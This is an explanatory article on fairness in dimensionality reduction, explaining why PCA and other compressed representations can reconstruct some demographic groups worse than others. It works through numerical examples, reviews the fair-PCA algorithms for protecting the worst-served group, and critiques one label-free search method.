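# Unequal error across demographic groups in dimensionality reduction, embeddings and compression

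## What it means for a representation to serve groups unequally

A bank's file on a customer may have hundreds of columns, and a photograph may have millions of pixel values, so most machine-learning systems first convert each record into a representation, a shorter or more convenient description, and use that in later steps. Shortening a record discards information, and more may be lost for some groups than for others. A group here is a set of people who share a demographic attribute such as sex, age band, ethnicity or accent. A method can therefore describe a population well on average while describing some groups within it badly.

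Researchers study two kinds of fairness in representations: whether a representation describes every group about equally well, and whether a person's group can be inferred from it. The two are easy to confuse because both are called fairness and each has its own version of "fair PCA".

### Principal component analysis and its error

Principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from 1901, is still the clearest example of the problem. It starts from a data matrix, a table with one row per person and one column per measurement. The analyst subtracts each column's average from its entries, so that every column averages zero. The covariance of two columns is then found by multiplying the two entries for each person and averaging the products. It is large and positive when people who are high on one measurement tend to be high on the other, as with height and arm span. The covariance matrix,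 Σ, lists the covariance of every pair of columns, with each column's variance on the diagonal.

Each row is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the table has columns. To project the points onto a line, one drops a perpendicular from each point and keeps only the place where it lands. Projection onto a plane, or onto a flat surface of more dimensions, works the same way, and the number of dimensions kept is the rank. If height and arm span rise together almost exactly, the points lie close to a sloping line, and a single number per person (the position along that line) does nearly the work of two. For a chosen rank, PCA finds the directions that keep the most variance overall, which are the leading eigenvectors of Σ. Whatever sticks out from those directions disappears. With $x_i$ for the row of person $i$, $P$ for the projection and $n$ for the number of people, the reconstruction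 error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - Px_i\rVert^2 \;=\; \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)-\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma).$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the original points and their reconstructions. The right side is the total variance minus the variance that the projection keeps, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The projection that keeps the most variance therefore also has the smallest error.

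The error for group $a$, $R_a(P)$, is the average error over that group's rows. The overall error is the average of the group errors, weighted by group size. PCA minimises this overall error regardless of how much the group errors differ.

Raw group errors can mislead, though, because some groups are harder to summarise than others. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, give an example with two groups in a plane. Group B lies exactly along a horizontal line, so one dimension is enough for it. Group A spreads out so evenly that every line serves it equally badly. Projecting onto the horizontal line leaves A with a large error and B with none, yet no other line would help A, and tilting the line would only hurt B. They therefore subtract from each group's error the lowest error it could have had with a projection of its own, of the same rank:

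$$\text{excess loss}_a(P) \;=\; R_a(P)-\min_{Q} R_a(Q).$$

On the horizontal line, both groups have an excess loss of zero. Samadi and colleagues call excess loss "reconstruction loss", while Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, call it "regret".

Excess loss also has a weakness. A radiologist reading a reconstructed scan has to cope with the raw error, even if no other projection of that rank would have done better. The designer also chooses the rank, and group A would lose nothing if the designer kept both dimensions.

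### Autoencoders, embeddings and compressed files

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a record into a short code, the decoder tries to rebuild the record from the code, and training adjusts both to reduce the average reconstruction error. Like PCA, an autoencoder compresses data, but it isn't restricted to flat surfaces. A later classifier usually takes the code as input instead of the raw record. Some systems flag records with high reconstruction error as unusual, and they would flag a group more often if the autoencoder rebuilt its records poorly.

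An embedding is a vector that a trained model assigns to a word, an image, a voice, a person or a node in a network, so that similar items lie close together. Most embeddings have no decoder, and so no reconstruction error to compare across groups, so they have to be judged by how well they work in the tasks that use them. A face-recognition gate, for instance, opens if the distance between two embeddings is below a threshold, so its decision depends almost directly on the representation. If the model places the faces of different people in one group too close together, the same threshold lets more impostors through in that group.

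Lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, discards detail to make a file smaller, and a decoder later produces an approximate copy for a person or a model to use. It is often the first step applied to the data, before anyone has decided what the data are for. Engineers measure the compressed file's size in bits instead of dimensions. Model compression, a related practice, shrinks the trained model instead of the data, so its losses appear as changed predictions.

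### Equal fidelity and removal

A representation has equal fidelity if it describes each group about equally well. Removal means that nobody can read group membership from the representation. Formally, the representation must be statistically independent of the group attribute. Recent papers often call removal "concept erasure" (for example, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026, in *KINDER*).

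A representation can remove all information about group membership and still have unequal error across groups. Suppose a lender has two scores for each applicant and will store only one number. Four-fifths of the applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B. The scores are independent of each other and follow bell curves centred on zero. The first has a variance of 4 in both groups, while the second has a variance of 1 in A and 9 in B. Across all applicants, the variance of the second score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. This is less than 4, so PCA keeps the first score, which has the same distribution in both groups and therefore reveals nothing about membership. But the mean squared error from dropping the second score is 1 for A and 9 for B. PCA fitted to B alone would have kept the second score, with an error of only 4, so B's excess loss is 5. A's excess loss is zero because PCA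 fitted to A alone would also have kept the first score.

If the second score now has a variance of 1 in both groups, and the first is centred on −10 in A and +10 in B, PCA again keeps the first score. Each group has an error of 1 and no excess loss, so fidelity is equal, but the sign of the stored number almost always identifies an applicant's group.

*Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (2025) sorts fair PCA methods into those that equalise approximation errors across groups and those that equalise the distributions of the projected data. The main method of the first kind is min-max fair PCA, which minimises the largest group loss. Attribute-removing PCA, the second kind, makes group membership hard to predict from the projected data. The criteria also vary within these families. *Achieving Fair PCA Using Joint Eigenvalue Decomposition* (2025), for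 example, lists equal reconstruction loss and equal reconstruction error as separate targets.

Researchers usually check whether group information has been removed by training a separate classifier to guess the group from the representation. The representation's decodability is how well that classifier does. Poor performance is limited evidence of removal because, as Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warn in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a later user with a more powerful model may recover what a weaker one could not. Both aims also normally require someone to specify in advance who belongs to which group. The method in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) is meant to avoid this requirement by searching the data for the split with the largest disparity.

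### Fairness in the decisions that follow

Most fairness criteria apply one step later, to predictions. Demographic parity requires the share of positive predictions to be the same in every group. For a lender, that means the same approval rate. Equalised odds requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group: among applicants who would repay, the lender approves equal shares of each group, and likewise among those who would default. With $\hat Y$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the true outcome and $A$ for the group, de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in machine learning*, write the two as

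$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1)$$

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y),\quad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

A representation by itself contains no positive or negative decisions, so neither formula applies to it. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, give this as one reason fairness had received little study in unsupervised learning, or machine learning without outcome labels. According to *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026), how to audit such representations is still underexplored. However, an auditor can measure reconstruction error and decodability before anyone has built a classifier.

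If removal makes a representation independent of group membership, any decision based on the representation alone is independent of it too. This guarantees demographic parity but not equalised odds. Let $p$ be the share of a group who would repay, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The lender then approves a share $f+p(t-f)$ of that group. If two groups differ in $p$ but satisfy equalised odds, so that $t$ and $f$ are the same for both, their approval rates match only when $t=f$, meaning the lender approves people who would repay no more often than people who would not. A useful classifier therefore cannot satisfy both criteria when repayment rates differ. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves a related limit on representations: when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, removal cannot succeed without harming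 performance.

Equal fidelity does not guarantee either criterion. Two groups can have identical reconstruction errors even if the representation preserves the part of the record that matters to the lender for only one of them.

### Where the questions came from

The aim of removing group information from representations goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). The paper proposed that an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, would turn people's records into representations free of group information, and vendors could then build whatever classifiers they liked on top. Its method assigns each person, with certain probabilities, to a set of prototypes (typical points in the data). It minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the difference between groups in their average assignment to each prototype, the squared reconstruction error, and a penalty for wrong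 predictions. Reconstruction was therefore part of the subject from the start, but the error was summed over everybody in the training set, so it can be small even when most of it comes from a minority.

Samadi and colleagues took up that neglected question five years later, after finding that PCA reconstructed photographs of women's faces less accurately than men's. They distinguished their goal from that of the earlier work, saying they wanted a similarly rich representation of both populations and did not mind if the two remained distinguishable. They also insisted on a single projection for everyone. Separate projections would remove the conflict between groups, but in their view using different models for different populations raises legal and ethical concerns.

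A third paper, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), uses "representation disparity" to mean high overall accuracy together with low accuracy on a minority, as when a speech recogniser works well for most people but fails on minority accents. The term can mislead, because the definition concerns a model's prediction loss and does not depend on any intermediate representation. Like the work of Samadi and colleagues, the paper points out that a good average can hide a badly served group. It adds that the disparity can grow over time, because badly served users leave, the next round of training has less data about them, and the error increases. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, and after 500 rounds one of them had almost vanished from the data.

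### Representational and allocative harm

Whether an unequal representation harms anyone is a separate question. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, set out the usual terms for these harms in 2017, in a paper with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach that she lists as "The Problem With Bias" and in a keynote talk at a large machine-learning conference. According to Gizmodo's report on the talk, *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, an allocative harm occurs when a system gives or withholds an opportunity or resource, as when a bank's software keeps refusing mortgages to women. A representational harm occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group, whether or not anybody loses a resource, as when Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas. A representational harm can lead to an allocative one. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that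 searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks, and an employer who looks up an applicant may act on that association.

Samadi and colleagues claim a link between PCA and representational harm, arguing that if the standard first step in data analysis describes men better than women, the new data set is itself an unacceptable sketch of the world. This argument depends on two senses of the word "representation". In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the harm as damage to a group's standing in society, which occurs when people see outputs that stereotype or erase the group. A blurred or altered face might have that effect, but a column of projected numbers that nobody looks at has no obvious effect of that kind.

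A third category, quality-of-service harm, fits most of the cases better. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2022) describes it as a system performing worse for people of a particular identity. One of its examples is speech recognition with word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The people served worse do extra work, changing how they talk so that the software recognizes their words. If the same software processes job-application videos, its worse performance can lead to an allocative harm. Unequal reconstruction error occurs at the start of such a process, and whether it affects anyone depends on how later steps handle the missing information.

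### The surveys

Surveys cover removal far better than equal fidelity. De Bodt and colleagues, in a six-page survey from April 2026, tabulate nineteen fairness criteria for predictions. For unsupervised learning, they describe a shift to "representational neutrality", meaning representations that do not encode protected attributes and clusters that stay demographically mixed. They leave out equal reconstruction error, so a newcomer could conclude that fair dimensionality reduction only means hiding the group. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, review the removal literature since Zemel and colleagues, mainly its neural networks, and test whether the methods actually remove the information. Their review does not cover how the remaining error divides among groups. The 2018 overview by Chouldechova and Roth, which came out of a workshop of about fifty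 experts, also treats fair representations only as removal.

Surveys that cover unsupervised learning tend to focus on clustering, which groups similar records. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that most fairness notions in this area require comparable proportions of protected groups across clusters. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) divides the unsupervised work into clustering, association rules and transfer learning, and mentions fair dimensionality reduction once, under regression. Clustering also has its own critical reviews, including *Whither Fair Clustering?* (2020), which finds that the principles behind the field's definitions are much narrower than those in supervised learning.

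The introductions to research papers are the more useful guides to equal fidelity. Xu and colleagues trace the research from Samadi and colleagues through faster algorithms, variants that compare raw errors, and recent statistical theory, and they treat the removal methods as a separate line of research. They cover only PCA and its close relatives. The evidence on embeddings, image compression and compressed models is scattered across the literatures on those technologies.

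## How a shared representation comes to lose more about one group

Because PCA minimises the average error, it can suit one group well and another badly if the groups vary along different directions. When every group averages zero in each column, the covariance matrix that PCA works from is itself an average,

$$\overline{\Sigma}=\sum_a q_a\Sigma_a,$$

where $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance matrix of group $a$ and $q_a$ is that group's share of the data. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance in $\overline{\Sigma}$, whichever groups that variance comes from.

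Suppose groups A and B each make up half of a data set with two uncorrelated columns. The columns have variances of 4 and 1 in A, and 2 and 4 in B. The average variances over both groups are 3 and 2.5, so rank-1 PCA keeps the first column and drops the second. A's reconstruction error is 1, the lowest it could be. B's error is 4, but it would have been 2 if PCA had kept the second column. The excess loss is therefore 0 for A and 2 for B.

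### Groups that vary in different directions

This result depends on the difference between the two covariance matrices. If A and B had the same leading directions, the shared projection would be the best one for each group separately, so neither would have excess loss, even if A were a hundred times larger than B.

A shared representation can also lose all of one group's variance. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three columns and two equally large groups. The columns have variances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in the first group, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. The averages are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.3, so PCA with a rank of 1 keeps only the first column, which holds 90% of the first group's variance and none of the second's. A direction that mixes the first and third columns could keep 36% in both.

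Groups can also differ in their averages. Suppose that A makes up 80% of the data and B 20%, and that their averages in some column are 5 apart. The analyst centres the column on the overall average, which is 1 away from A's average and 4 away from B's. If PCA then drops the column, these offsets add 1 to A's mean squared error and 16 to B's. Sampling equal numbers from each group does remove this source of inequality, because both offsets become 2.5 and add 6.25 to each group's error.

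### Why equal group sizes do not cure it

Sampling groups equally does not remove differences in their covariance. The groups in the two-column example were already the same size. Changing their sizes only changes how much weight each group's covariance matrix gets. If $w$ is A's share of the data, the average variances of the two columns are $2+2w$ and $4-3w$, so PCA keeps the first column when $w$ is above 0.4 and the second when it is below.

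If A's share is 41%, B is the majority but still has all of the excess loss. If A's share falls to 39%, PCA switches to the second column, and B's excess loss drops from 2 to 0 while A's rises from 0 to 3. At exactly 40%, every direction has the same average variance, so any of them is a valid PCA solution. No choice of group sizes forces PCA to return a compromise between the two columns in this example. Xu and colleagues prove that suitable weights do produce a compromise under certain conditions, but finding those weights requires an algorithm that uses each group's loss.

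The sudden switch also makes PCA unstable. Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, describe two groups that vary along perpendicular axes by almost the same amount. PCA keeps whichever axis has slightly more variance in the sample, and rarely a direction between the two. When they drew new samples from the same distribution, PCA sometimes favoured one group and sometimes the other. An auditor who finds a large gap in a single sample should therefore resample the data before concluding that PCA consistently disadvantages one group.

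### Differences in dimension and noise

Some groups need more dimensions than others. Suppose two equally large groups each have a total variance of 10. All of A's variance lies along one direction, while B's is spread evenly over ten other directions. A rank-5 PCA fitted to both groups keeps A's direction and four of B's, so A has no error and B has an error of 6. A rank-5 PCA fitted to B alone would keep five of B's directions, for an error of 5. Only 1 of B's 6 units of error therefore comes from sharing a projection with A, and the rest arises because B's data vary in more directions than a rank-5 projection can keep.

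Noise can also raise a group's raw error without raising its excess loss. Fries and colleagues consider groups whose measurements contain different amounts of random noise, with the noise equally strong in every column within each group. If a group's noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the data have $p$ columns and the rank is $r$, the noise raises the group's raw error by $(p-r)\sigma^2$ under any projection. The group's lowest possible error rises by the same amount, so its excess loss stays the same. For 1,764-pixel photographs and a 20-dimensional representation, $p-r$ is 1,744, so even a slight difference in camera noise between two groups could produce a large gap in raw error.

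The cancellation is exact only when the covariance matrices are known exactly, although Fries and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with limited data. It fails if the noise is concentrated in a few columns, because such noise can change which directions PCA keeps.

### Choosing a measure

Raw error measures how much of a group's data the projection loses, while excess loss measures how much of that loss comes from sharing the projection with other groups. To combine the figures for several groups, an analyst can look at the gap between them or only at the worst-off group.

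These choices lead to different projections. In the example with two columns, let $c$ be the squared cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and the first axis. Then $c=1$ means keeping the first column, $c=0$ means keeping the second, and values in between mix the two. The raw errors are

$$R_A=4-3c,\qquad R_B=2+2c.$$

Subtracting the lowest possible errors, 1 for A and 2 for B, gives excess losses of $3-3c$ and $2c$. The average error is $3-0.5c$.

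| What the projection minimises | $c$ | Raw error (A, B) | Excess loss (A, B) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (ordinary PCA) | 1 | 1, 4 | 0, 2 | 2.5 |
| Worst excess loss | 0.6 | 2.2, 3.2 | 1.2, 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Worst raw error | 0.4 | 2.8, 2.8 | 1.8, 0.8 | 2.8 |

Minimising the worst raw error makes the two raw errors equal, but it raises A's error substantially. B's data are harder to summarise, so its error can never fall below 2, and the projection has to move well away from A's best direction to equalise the two. A now has the larger excess loss, so this projection is unfair to A by that measure, whereas the one at $c=0.6$ is unfair to B if we compare raw errors.

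Fries and colleagues also consider dividing each group's error by its total variance, so that groups with large variances do not dominate the comparison. In the example this gives another answer, $c=0.5$, where each group keeps half its variance. They prove that the worst-case versions of these objectives generally have different solutions, even though maximising variance and minimising error give the same answer in ordinary PCA.

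The gap between groups is the riskiest of these measures to optimise. Pelegrina and Duarte (2022), in *A novel approach for Fair Principal Component Analysis based on eigendecomposition*, use the squared difference between two groups' raw errors. If the groups have the same total variance, projecting onto a direction in which neither group varies gives a gap of zero, but the representation then contains no information about anyone. A less extreme version of this happened on credit records reduced to between four and six dimensions, where an earlier method that Pelegrina and Duarte tested almost closed the gap but raised both groups' errors. One version of their own method therefore prevents either group's error from exceeding that of the worse-served group under ordinary PCA.

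Minimising the worst group's loss avoids this problem, because making the better-served group worse off does not lower the maximum. Samadi and colleagues prove that, with two groups, the projection that minimises the larger excess loss gives both groups the same excess loss, as in the middle row of the table. With three or more groups, the losses may remain unequal.

Papers also differ in which objective they call "fair PCA". Samadi and colleagues use the name for minimising the worst excess loss of any group, while Tantipongpipat and colleagues, the same team, use it for maximising the smallest variance that any group keeps. Both definitions give $c=0.6$ in the example only because each group's best direction has the same variance, 4.

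Excess loss is harder to estimate than raw error. A projection fitted to one group also fits chance patterns in that group's data, especially if the group is small. The group's lowest possible error then looks lower than it is, and its excess loss looks higher. Fitting the projections on some people and measuring the errors on others reduces this bias.

### Faces and credit records

Samadi and colleagues tested PCA on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs often used in face-recognition research. Each image has 42 by 42 pixels, represented as 1,764 numbers. When PCA reduced the images to 20 dimensions, the error for women exceeded the error for men by as much as 10% of the total error.

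Men far outnumber women in this collection, with 10,270 images of men and 2,962 of women in the version that Pelegrina and Duarte used. To test whether this imbalance explained the gap, Samadi and colleagues drew 20 samples of 1,000 faces, with men and women equally likely to appear, and found that the gap remained when they averaged the results.

That test rules out unequal numbers as the whole explanation, but it compared raw errors. Photographs of women may vary more, for instance in hairstyle, which would give them a higher raw error under any projection. Samadi and colleagues also measured excess loss, which was much higher for women than for men, so sharing a projection did raise women's error more than men's. However, they report that result for the collection as a whole, where men dominate the average. The published results don't show how much of women's excess loss would remain with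 equal numbers. Squared pixel error is also a poor guide to whether a reconstructed face still looks like the same person.

Pelegrina and Duarte's other data set contains credit records from Taiwan for 24,615 people with more education and 5,385 with less. PCA had a higher reconstruction error for the less educated group, and the groups' excess losses also differed. The reconstruction error fell to zero for both groups at 21 dimensions, because the original records have only 21.

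The columns in credit records have different units, so Samadi and colleagues first rescaled each one to a variance of 1. This common step changes how much variance each column contributes, so it can change which directions PCA keeps and which group loses more.

Pelegrina and Duarte repeated the comparison on the faces, the credit records and a set of 26,551 law-school records, which they divided into Black students and everyone else. They then balanced each data set by cutting the larger group to the size of the smaller one. After balancing, their method still found a projection with a smaller gap than ordinary PCA's in all three. This supports the finding that gaps persist when groups are the same size, though again only for raw error. To balance the groups, they kept the first records in each file instead of drawing them at random, which could bias the comparison if the files were in some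 meaningful order.

### Searching for the worst-served group without labels

All of these comparisons need group labels, which an organisation may not have or may not be allowed to collect. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* searches without labels for the split of the data with the largest gap in excess loss.

The search starts with two small groups of records drawn at random, each with five times as many records as the data have columns. It then adds the remaining records one at a time. For each new record, it fits PCA to all the records so far and to each group separately, works out the loss each group would have with the record included, and puts the record in the group with the larger loss. Once every record has a group, the search goes through the data again and moves a record to the other group whenever the move widens the gap, as long as neither group falls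 below its starting size. After 15 passes, the search returns the split with the widest gap.

The researchers applied this to 2,000 records from a data set on student dropout. They rescaled its 36 columns to run from 0 to 1 and used a rank of 9, enough to keep about 80% of the variance. The search divided the students into groups of 1,258 and 742, with average losses of 0.06 and 5.46.

The researchers then looked for columns that distinguished the two groups. Daytime or evening attendance stood out most, followed by the student's course. They describe gender as a secondary factor, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gender contributed more to the principal components of the worse-served group than to those of the other group. But when the researchers searched for rules that predict group membership from a single column, gender appeared among the top rules for the worse-served group in only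 1 of 30 runs. It appeared more often in rules that combined it with other columns.

### A large gap can appear in data without groups

The search looks for the widest gap, so it will find one even where no real groups exist. Suppose a data set has 80 points, with 20 at each corner of a rectangle: (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1). Rank-1 PCA keeps the horizontal axis, and every point has a raw error of 1. Group A gets half of the points at (2, 1) and half of those at (−2, −1), and group B gets the rest. A's points all lie on one sloping line, so a projection fitted to A alone would have no error, and A's excess loss is 1. B's is about 0.14. The gap is 0.86, although every point in A has an identical point in B.

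Statisticians have studied the same problem in clustering. In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026), Chen and Gao simulated data in which a clustering algorithm split a single group into two clusters with the same true average. A standard test for a difference between the clusters gave a false positive in 85% to 100% of the simulations. The test assumes that someone chose the groups before seeing the data, but the algorithm used the data to form clusters that were far apart.

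One remedy is to find the groups in one part of the data and measure the gap in another. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, an audit of software that the Dutch student-finance agency had used to select students for fraud checks. They also lacked labels for individual students, so they searched for clusters of students whom the software often rated as high risk. In simulations with no true differences, the clusters differed substantially in the data used to find them but not in held-out data. In the real audit, the differences remained. Among held-out students from 2014, the software had rated 49% of one cluster as high risk, compared with 14% of everyone else. According to national statistics, the traits common in this cluster, such as vocational education and living near one's parents, were also more common among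 students with a non-European migration background.

However, held-out data may not be enough for the PCA search. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, warn that false positives persist even when one data set is used to define the groups and another to compare their averages. Assigning new records to groups can recreate the difference if the assignment uses the same columns as the comparison. The Dutch audit largely avoided this in its simulations because the outcome being compared was separate from the columns that defined the clusters. In the PCA search, the same columns would determine both a new student's group and the reconstruction error.

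A more direct check would be to simulate data with the same overall covariance but no groups, run the same search many times, and see how large the gap usually gets. The researchers compared their search with two alternatives on real data, but they report no such simulation. The gap of 5.4 on the student records therefore cannot be taken as evidence that a group is badly served.

### Problems with the sorting method and the reported losses

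One of those alternatives sorts the records by raw error under the shared projection and puts the top half in one group. This does not always maximise the gap in excess loss, which is the researchers' goal, because excess loss also depends on how low each group's error could be with its own projection. The researchers are therefore wrong to describe sorting as the exact solution whenever the shared projection is fixed. In the rectangle, every point has the same raw error, so sorting cannot find the split with a gap of 0.86.

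On the student records, sorting produced a gap of only 0.10, compared with 5.40 for the main search. The researchers attribute the difference to their search adjusting the shared projection and the split together. But once every record has a group, the two groups always add up to the whole data set, so moving a record between them changes each group's own best projection but not the shared one. Sorting ignores the groups' own best projections.

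The reported losses also do not match the definition of excess loss. The algorithm's steps instead use the squared distance between a group's reconstruction under the shared projection and its reconstruction under its own projection. In the example with two columns, ordinary PCA gives B an excess loss of 2, but this squared distance is 6.

A later result in the same paper confirms that something is wrong. Ordinary PCA has the lowest average error of any projection of its rank. Each group's lowest possible error is a constant, so PCA also has the lowest average excess loss, and no other projection of that rank can reduce the excess loss of both groups at once. Yet when the researchers divided the students into 1,808 daytime and 192 evening students and applied a fairness correction, the reported losses fell from 2.20 and 1.06 to 0.13 for both groups. They must have measured something other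 than excess loss, or treated the data differently in the two calculations.

The search also gives different answers on different runs. The researchers ran it 30 times from different random starting groups and compared the splits by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of records two groups share divided by the number that appear in either. The typical value was 0.55. Two random splits of the students into groups of 1,258 and 742 would give a similarity of about 0.46 between the larger groups.

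## Algorithms that protect the worst-represented group in PCA

Ordinary PCA takes a single eigenvector calculation. Finding the projection that minimizes the largest group loss takes more computation, and how much more depends mostly on the number of groups. For two groups, finding the best projection takes little more time than ordinary PCA. For three or more, the usual methods may have to keep an extra dimension. If the number of groups can grow with the data, nobody knows an efficient way to find the exact answer, and there probably isn't one.

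### The min-max problem

Let $V_a$ be the most variance that any projection of rank $r$ can keep for group $a$. The group's excess loss under a shared projection $P$ is then $V_a-\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma_a)$, and min-max fair PCA looks for

$$\min_{P}\;\max_{a}\;\bigl[V_a-\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma_a)\bigr]$$

over all projections of rank $r$. Putting the group's total variance in place of $V_a$ gives the version that minimises the worst raw error, so the same algorithms usually handle both.

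The expression in brackets is easy to work with because it is linear in $P$, but the set of projections is hard to optimise over because it is not convex. A convex set contains every point between any two of its members, and efficient optimisation methods generally need one. A projection of rank $r$ has $r$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The average of the projection onto the first column and the projection onto the second has two eigenvalues of one half, so it isn't a projection.

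### Relaxing the problem and rounding the answer

Samadi and colleagues get around this in two stages. In the first, they widen the search to all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most $r$. This set is convex, and semidefinite programming, a standard technique for optimising over such matrices, finds the member with the smallest worst-group loss. Every projection of rank $r$ belongs to the set, so this loss is never higher than the best projection's. But the matrix may have many fractional eigenvalues and so need far more than $r$ dimensions.

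The second stage removes most of the fractions. It keeps the matrix's eigenvectors and uses a linear program to choose new eigenvalues. If the data have $p$ columns, the program has $p+1$ unknowns: the $p$ eigenvalues and the worst loss, $z$. It has three kinds of constraint:

- $z$ must be at least A's loss and at least B's loss (two constraints).
- The eigenvalues must add up to at most $r$ (one constraint).
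- Each eigenvalue must lie between 0 and 1.

A linear program like this one has an optimal solution at a corner of the allowed region, where at least as many constraints hold exactly as there are unknowns. Here there are $p+1$ unknowns, so at least $p+1$ constraints hold exactly. At most three of these concern the losses or the sum, so at least $p-2$ eigenvalues are exactly 0 or 1, and at most two are fractions. Because $r$ is a whole number, two fractions must add up to 1, and $r-1$ other eigenvalues equal 1. The solution then has $r+1$ dimensions, which explains the "one extra dimension" in the paper's title. With $k$ groups, the same count allows up to $k$ fractions and $k-1$ extra dimensions.

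In the earlier two-group example, where the columns have variances of 4 and 1 in A and 2 and 4 in B, a semidefinite solver may return a matrix with eigenvalues of 0.6 for the first column and 0.4 for the second. Both groups then have an excess loss of 1.2, which is the best possible at rank 1. But both eigenvalues are fractions, and the linear program leaves them unchanged, so the answer has two dimensions.

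The algorithm has one more step, because a matrix with a fractional eigenvalue is not a projection. If we multiply a coordinate by $\mu$ when we reconstruct a record, the error is $(1-\mu)^2$ of that coordinate's variance, whereas the linear program uses $1-\lambda$. Samadi and colleagues therefore set $\mu=1-\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ to make the two equal. In the example, this shrinks the first column to about 37% of its value and the second to about 23%. The raw errors are then 2.2 for A and 3.2 for B, the same as under the best one-dimensional projection.

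This is an odd use of two dimensions, since keeping both columns unshrunk would reconstruct every record perfectly. In general, projecting onto the $r+1$ directions without shrinking them never increases either group's error. The shrinking makes the losses equal, which is useful for the proof, but a designer who can use the extra dimension has little reason to apply it.

Solving the semidefinite program takes most of the running time. Its theoretical running time grows as $p^{6.5}$, where $p$ is the number of columns, so doubling the columns multiplies the work by about 90. For their experiments, Samadi and colleagues used a faster approximate method that repeats ordinary PCA with changing group weights. They report that it takes at most 10 to 15 times as long as ordinary PCA and handles up to a thousand columns in less than a minute.

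### When the groups end up with equal losses

The earlier result that two groups have equal excess losses under the best projection has a short proof. Suppose group A's excess loss were higher than group B's. It would still be higher after a slight enough turn of the projection, so no such turn can reduce it, or the original projection would not have been the best. For a single group, a projection that no slight turn can improve is already the best one, so A's excess loss must be zero. B's is lower, so it would have to be negative, which is impossible.

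This argument does not work for raw error, because a group's lowest possible raw error is usually above zero. A's data can be so spread out that its error exceeds B's under every projection.

With three or more groups, the argument shows only that at least two groups share the largest excess loss. A third can be better off. Tantipongpipat and colleagues give an example with two columns and three groups:

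| Group | Variance of column 1 | Variance of column 2 | Covariance | Excess loss under the best projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.30 |

The best direction lies close to the first column. Any small rotation of it that reduces the loss for group 2 increases the loss for group 3, and vice versa. Group 1 has a lower loss than either, and raising its loss to match theirs would not help any group.

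### Fewer extra dimensions

Tantipongpipat and colleagues later showed that no extra dimension is needed when there are two groups. They improved on the earlier result by letting the eigenvectors rotate, instead of fixing them and adjusting only the eigenvalues.

Suppose $s$ eigenvalues of the relaxed solution are strictly between 0 and 1. The part of the matrix that contains them is a symmetric block with $s(s+1)/2$ independent entries. A change to this block must preserve the sum of the eigenvalues and the variance kept for $k-1$ of the groups, which gives $k$ equations. If the block has more than $k$ independent entries, some nonzero change satisfies all the equations. The algorithm follows that change, in whichever direction does not reduce the variance kept for the remaining group, until another eigenvalue reaches 0 or 1. It repeats this until $s(s+1)/2$ is no larger than $k$.

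With two groups, the algorithm can continue whenever two eigenvalues are fractional, because they give three free entries and only two equations. It therefore stops with at most one fractional eigenvalue. One fraction and a set of ones cannot add up to a whole number, so no fractions remain and the final matrix is a true projection of rank $r$. In the two-group example, the algorithm raises the off-diagonal entry from 0 to 0.49. This changes neither group's loss, because the columns are uncorrelated in both groups. The eigenvalues change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 1 and 0, which gives a projection onto a single sloping direction.

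For $k$ groups, the number of extra dimensions is at most

$$\left\lfloor \sqrt{2k+\tfrac14}-\tfrac32 \right\rfloor .$$

| Number of groups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier limit on extra dimensions ($k-1$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Improved limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

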